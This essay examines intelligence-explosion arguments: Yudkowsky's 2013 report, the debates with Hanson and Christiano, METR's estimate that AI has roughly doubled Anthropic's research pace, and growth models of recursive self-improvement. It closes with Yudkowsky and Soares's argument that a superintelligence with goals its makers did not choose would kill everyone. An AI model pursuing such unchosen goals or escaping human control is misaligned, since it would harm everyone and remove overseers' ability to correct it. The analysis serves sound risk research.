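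In section 3.9 of the 2013 report, Yudkowsky takes Hanson's point more seriously. If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leading country ought to pull further and further ahead. It doesn't, because knowledge crosses borders, and China could grow faster than Australia by importing what others had already learned. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements ever reached the chimpanzees. The outcome for AI therefore depends on whether improvements spread like technology or stay put like genes. Yudkowsky describes the two extremes:

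| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely |
| Research | Leading projects keep it secret | Selling a discovery pays better than hiding it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | Other AIs and published research |
| Leads | A lead of seven days can become decisive | Leads stay small and laggards catch up |

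Yudkowsky expected a takeoff closer to the local extreme, mainly because he expected very large returns. If a trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find the same trick in that time. That is true, but it makes the case for a local takeoff depend on the size of the returns, which Hanson disputed. Yudkowsky conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and this moved him "significantly" towards thinking a global takeoff possible. He didn't think a global takeoff would necessarily be safer for people, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

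Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because one team with a fairly simple design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He thought one more such tool was little evidence that a simple design could do most of what people do.

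Hanson's reply was reasonable in 2017. AlphaGo Zero never changed its own learning method, and other teams soon copied it from the published paper. The following spring, Facebook released its own program that could beat professionals. Language models later had the breadth Hanson found missing. Their basic training method is also fairly simple, so Yudkowsky was closer to right about simplicity. But several companies built them at nearly the same time, as Hanson would have predicted.

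The conditions in the table are now mixed. The leading models are all networks of much the same kind, which favours a global takeoff, but the laboratories increasingly keep their methods secret, which favours a local one. Developers can't directly copy a skill from one network into a different one, but they can train the second network on text that the first generates. A company that sells access to its model therefore also gives its rivals text they can use to train their own.

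### Trained weights and AI-written code

Yudkowsky imagined an AI reading its own source code. The code that runs a language model is short, and the model's abilities are almost entirely in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can make no more sense of its own weights than a person can. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do, but they can't yet read a large network the way a programmer reads source code.

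AI systems are therefore much better at programming than at understanding themselves. The second step on the chapter's separate scale for understanding is knowing what two implementations of a stack (a simple way of storing data) have in common. Yudkowsky wrote that this was beyond the AI of 2002, but any current model can explain it. At the fourth step, an AI could explain, without gaps, how the idea of intelligence connects to its own thinking, and how that thinking connects to its code and stored data. Nobody can do that for a large trained network.

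AI has nevertheless begun to improve AI by another route. Models write most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for training their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no AI can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself. The company's whole research operation, including its people, is improving itself. When a model improves the training program, the model itself stays the same, and the benefit comes only once the company has trained the next one.

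An AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled Anthropic's reported code output, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can raise that output. People who used to spend half their time coding would at most double their output, even if coding now took no time.

The most direct measurement of the overall effect comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on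 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The public evidence is mostly one index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding every other developer's models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump with ordinary progress before and after it. Including the unreleased models makes sustained acceleration the better reading.

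METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers have to take its word for this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up. Even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. An earlier discrepancy gives some reason to want more of it published. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had not yet sped up the company's progress by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already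 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic is somewhere between the third and fourth of Yudkowsky's stages. By those figures, the company is progressing at twice its old rate, but would be progressing at only about 1.2 times that rate without AI's contribution to the speedup, so AI accounts for roughly two fifths of the present pace. That is too much for the second stage. Anthropic could still be in the third if the models mostly carry out people's ideas very quickly, and the published figures don't show how many of the ideas come from the models.

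To double the overall pace of AI progress, the researchers themselves must speed up by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

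## How much intelligence does intelligence buy?

AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how large the returns on that research are, which is the central question of Yudkowsky's 2013 report.

### A pile of uranium bricks

He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

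Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. The prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, gave a *k* of 0.9946 by themselves. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

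Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. For AI he counts improvements instead of neutrons, and the delay between them matters as much as *k*. An AI that rewrites its own code could benefit immediately, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Present models are in between, because their improvements have to wait for the next training run.

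The report describes three possible outcomes:

- **Intelligence fizzle**, with *k* below 1. Each improvement makes the next one less likely, and AI never matters much.
- **Intelligence combustion**, with *k* slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
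- **Intelligence explosion**, with *k* far above 1 and short delays. One AI improves itself until it is far beyond human ability.

The argument for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. Suppose *w* units of effort return log(*w*) units of improvement, using the natural logarithm. An effort of 1,000 then returns 6.908. If the AI adds this to its original effort, the return rises only to log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Multiplying the original effort by a million would only triple the return.

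An early draft used a different formula, log(*w*) + log(log(*w*)) and so on. A reader commenting on the announcement, Yudkowsky's *New report* (2013), pointed out that this sum breaks down. When *w* is 1,000, the fourth term is negative and the fifth is undefined. The reader also asked what units the formula used. That is still a fair question about the later version, which adds improvement to effort as if they were the same thing.

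The same reader wanted more about computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Others replied that a problem can be extremely hard in the worst case but easy in the cases that matter. For example, cells fold proteins all the time, although the general problem may be intractable. Readers also complained about the draft's opening, which described I. J. Good's change of name.

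### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of human intelligence. If minds became sharply harder to improve as they got better, each step should have taken much longer than the one before. By the report's rough dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. He acknowledges that this proves little unless the steps were about equally large.

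His argument from brain size is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were worth little, brains would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. That increase is also modest, which counts against the claim that each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

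But evolution selects for having more offspring, which isn't the same as being better at designing minds. If our ancestors preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer than their rivals, small gains in intelligence could have brought large reproductive gains. Yudkowsky concedes that any such effect should lower the estimate of what an AI would gain.

To show how slow natural selection is, he uses a formula from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With *N* = 500,000 and *s* = 0.03, this is 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. The mutation also has only a 2*s* chance, here 6%, of spreading at all. Evolution's head start of millions of years is therefore less intimidating than it sounds, because an engineer can adopt a 3% improvement the same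 afternoon. (Selection can work on many mutations at once, so 875 generations is not the time per improvement.)

The formula also limits how far returns could have fallen. If the typical advantage had dropped to 0.3%, each mutation would have needed 8,750 generations to spread and would nearly always have disappeared, so brains would have stopped improving.

Evolution got these results by weak self-improvement, since *Homo erectus* never worked on its own genes. Yudkowsky infers that a strongly self-improving AI would climb faster and faster up a curve that evolution climbed at a steady pace.

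### Bottleneck or breakthrough

From this, Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving mind will either be too weak to find significant improvements and get stuck without outside help, like every AI of 2013, or be strong enough to keep improving and soon enter a fast intelligence explosion. Some minds of intermediate ability would make slow, steady progress by themselves, but he thinks this range could be narrow.

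This prediction is hard to test on the AI industry because current systems get a lot of outside help. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is for people and AI working together. An AI that would get stuck alone can still speed up its developers for years, so the industry can move gradually through a range of ability that a lone AI would cross quickly or never reach.

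*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 blog post, made much the same objection within days of the report's announcement. It criticised Yudkowsky for treating the engineers behind faster chips as constant, when their education, software and computers had changed even though their genes hardly had. It argued that the intelligence explosion was already under way in the combination of people and machines. This describes what has happened since well, but it doesn't show that progress would keep the same pace once people were no longer the slowest part of the process.

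The difference between humans and chimpanzees may also come largely from gains that can happen only once. Language and writing, which an AI can't invent again, let people build on what others had learned, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. If most of our advantage comes from shared knowledge, a better brain may help less than the Moon landing suggests.

Yudkowsky replies that our species is young and has probably not yet gained most of the benefit of any such threshold. Printing brought large further gains thousands of years after writing, which would be surprising if writing had already provided nearly all the benefit. He also doubts that we have crossed all the important thresholds, since people still lack most of the advantages of digital minds.

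Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly settle this. Going from no shared knowledge to a little could be worth more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. Language models make this objection somewhat stronger than in 2013, because they already start with much of humanity's written knowledge and further gains have to come from somewhere else.

### Christiano on chimpanzees and gradual progress

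Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the use of evolution as evidence in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He was addressing the case for fast takeoff in general, though Yudkowsky later answered by pointing to the 2013 report. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution wasn't selecting for those abilities, which improved quickly once our ancestors' circumstances began to reward them. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise without a similar jump. According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Christiano's argument that name in 2020.

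Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so this is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that his scenario is still much faster than any mainstream view.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims don't matter. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that could build nuclear reactors, so there must be designs in which a small change brings a very wide range of abilities, and AI researchers could come across one too. He added that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have much less than 10% of the effect.

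His reply shows that such a jump is possible, but Christiano was asking how likely one is when thousands of people are already looking for anything that makes AI more useful. We can't estimate that from the evolutionary record, because it contains one case, and nobody was trying to build a general intelligence then.

They also disagreed about feedback. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001 lead to hugely different results, which is true in the long run. At 0.999, one neutron starts a chain that averages 1,000 neutrons and ends, while at 1.001 the expected number grows forever. But after a hundred rounds, the first reaction has shrunk by only about 10% and the second has grown by about 10%. People would have about eight years to notice the difference if each round took a month,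 but less than two minutes if each took a second. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires short delays between rounds as well as a threshold.

Christiano expected AI to first double the overall speed of AI research, then double it again in perhaps six months and again in three. He also expected coding assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad and eventually make programmers much faster. They improved roughly as he expected, and if METR is right, research at Anthropic doubled in speed before any AI could develop its successor alone. This part of the gradual view has held up well. But world output still grows by only a few percent a year. Yudkowsky had expected regulation and slow adoption to keep it near its old trend until very late.

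### Ideas that get harder to find

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) criticises the general thesis, mainly as argued by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. It cites Yudkowsky's report only in passing and doesn't answer the report's evidence from evolution. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

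Thorstad applies the same point to computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up the pace of Moore's law only by greatly increasing their research, as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it.

Ideas do get harder to find, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if research capacity grows fast enough to compensate. The chip example favours Yudkowsky. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had been doing the research, *k* would have been well above 1, although waiting for new factories would have made every round slow.

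Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But that depends on the scale, and chess ratings are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. He invites defenders to propose a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. In 2025 METR published a candidate, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The METR result doesn't show that the trend can continue once research spending stops growing, which is the harder part of Thorstad's challenge to meet.

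### The models that the report asked for

Yudkowsky asked researchers to turn each position into explicit curves relating effort to results, state which curves the historical evidence rules out, and compare the positions in one framework. He did not supply a model himself. The most ambitious version of this work would give probabilities for different outcomes. He expected the eventual answer to be "AI go FOOM", but thought early attempts would more probably end in "Dunno".

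Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, built one of the first detailed models of takeoff speeds in 2023. As *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains, the model estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of jobs and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

Daniel Eth and Davidson consider the narrower question of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Their key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so one doubling of efficiency doubles the effort, which produces *r* more doublings. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

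The underlying equation comes from the economics of growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of software, *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, so the model already includes Thorstad's objection. A λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If AIs do the research, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. That rate rises when *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

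Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* would be about 2. The research group Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could well be above 1 when AI takes over the research, though improvements would eventually run out.

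In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median *r* of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

The width of that range matters more than its middle. With λ set to 1, an *r* of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes about two months. With an *r* of 3.6, each doubling takes 61% as long as the last, and with an *r* of 0.4, it takes 2.8 times as long. The range therefore includes both progress that keeps slowing down and a very fast intelligence explosion, which is close to the "Dunno" that Yudkowsky predicted.

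Small choices of method can also move an estimate most of the way to 1. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, originally gave *r* as 1.51 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. A commenter read the figure in the paper's source as 1.077. Davidson's co-author agreed that the number needed correcting, but had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same table.

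Another commenter doubted that twice as many copies of an AI would do twice as much research, because identical researchers share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that a laboratory has to accept less talented people as it hires more, while every copy of its best researcher is equally good. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured how they balance for thousands or millions of copies.

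*Rebooting the singularity* also separates a strong version of the thesis from a weaker one, which it calls nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This limits how much reassurance Thorstad's paper can offer, because growth well short of his definition could still be too fast for people to manage.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't create more chips. How much this limits progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two are equally important and hard to substitute, with what economists call an elasticity of substitution of one half. Unlimited thinking would then only double the pace of research. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can keep raising the pace even when the number of chips is fixed.

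Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes. Their second model accounts for the rising cost of experiments on the largest AI systems as those systems grow. In that model, researchers and computing power are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. The answer depends on how many discoveries need tests at full size, and data from four companies aren't enough to determine that.

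Cotra's square-root assumption about labour falls between the two models, and it could determine whether a software-only explosion continues. Suppose researchers and computing power grew equally fast in the past and *r* was estimated at 1.4. If only the number of AI researchers grows from now on, the square root halves *r* to 0.7, and the explosion dies out. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of labour alone, since the company was also adding computing power.

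### Yudkowsky's present view

Yudkowsky no longer bases his argument that AI is dangerous on a fast takeoff. He was already moving this way in 2021, when he imagined AI doubling the world economy over a four-year period before anyone built a more general system. He told Christiano, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He also doubted that governments would use the extra time well, citing their response to Covid.

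In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that training gives AI goals its makers did not choose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach superintelligence, but their conclusion doesn't require one. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that speed still matters, because in a gradual takeoff people could learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes.

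The book answers that methods tested on an AI too weak to overpower people have to work the first time on one that could. That gap exists however fast the takeoff is. But a slow takeoff would let researchers study AIs much closer to being able to overpower people, so Collier's objection still counts against the confidence of the book's title.
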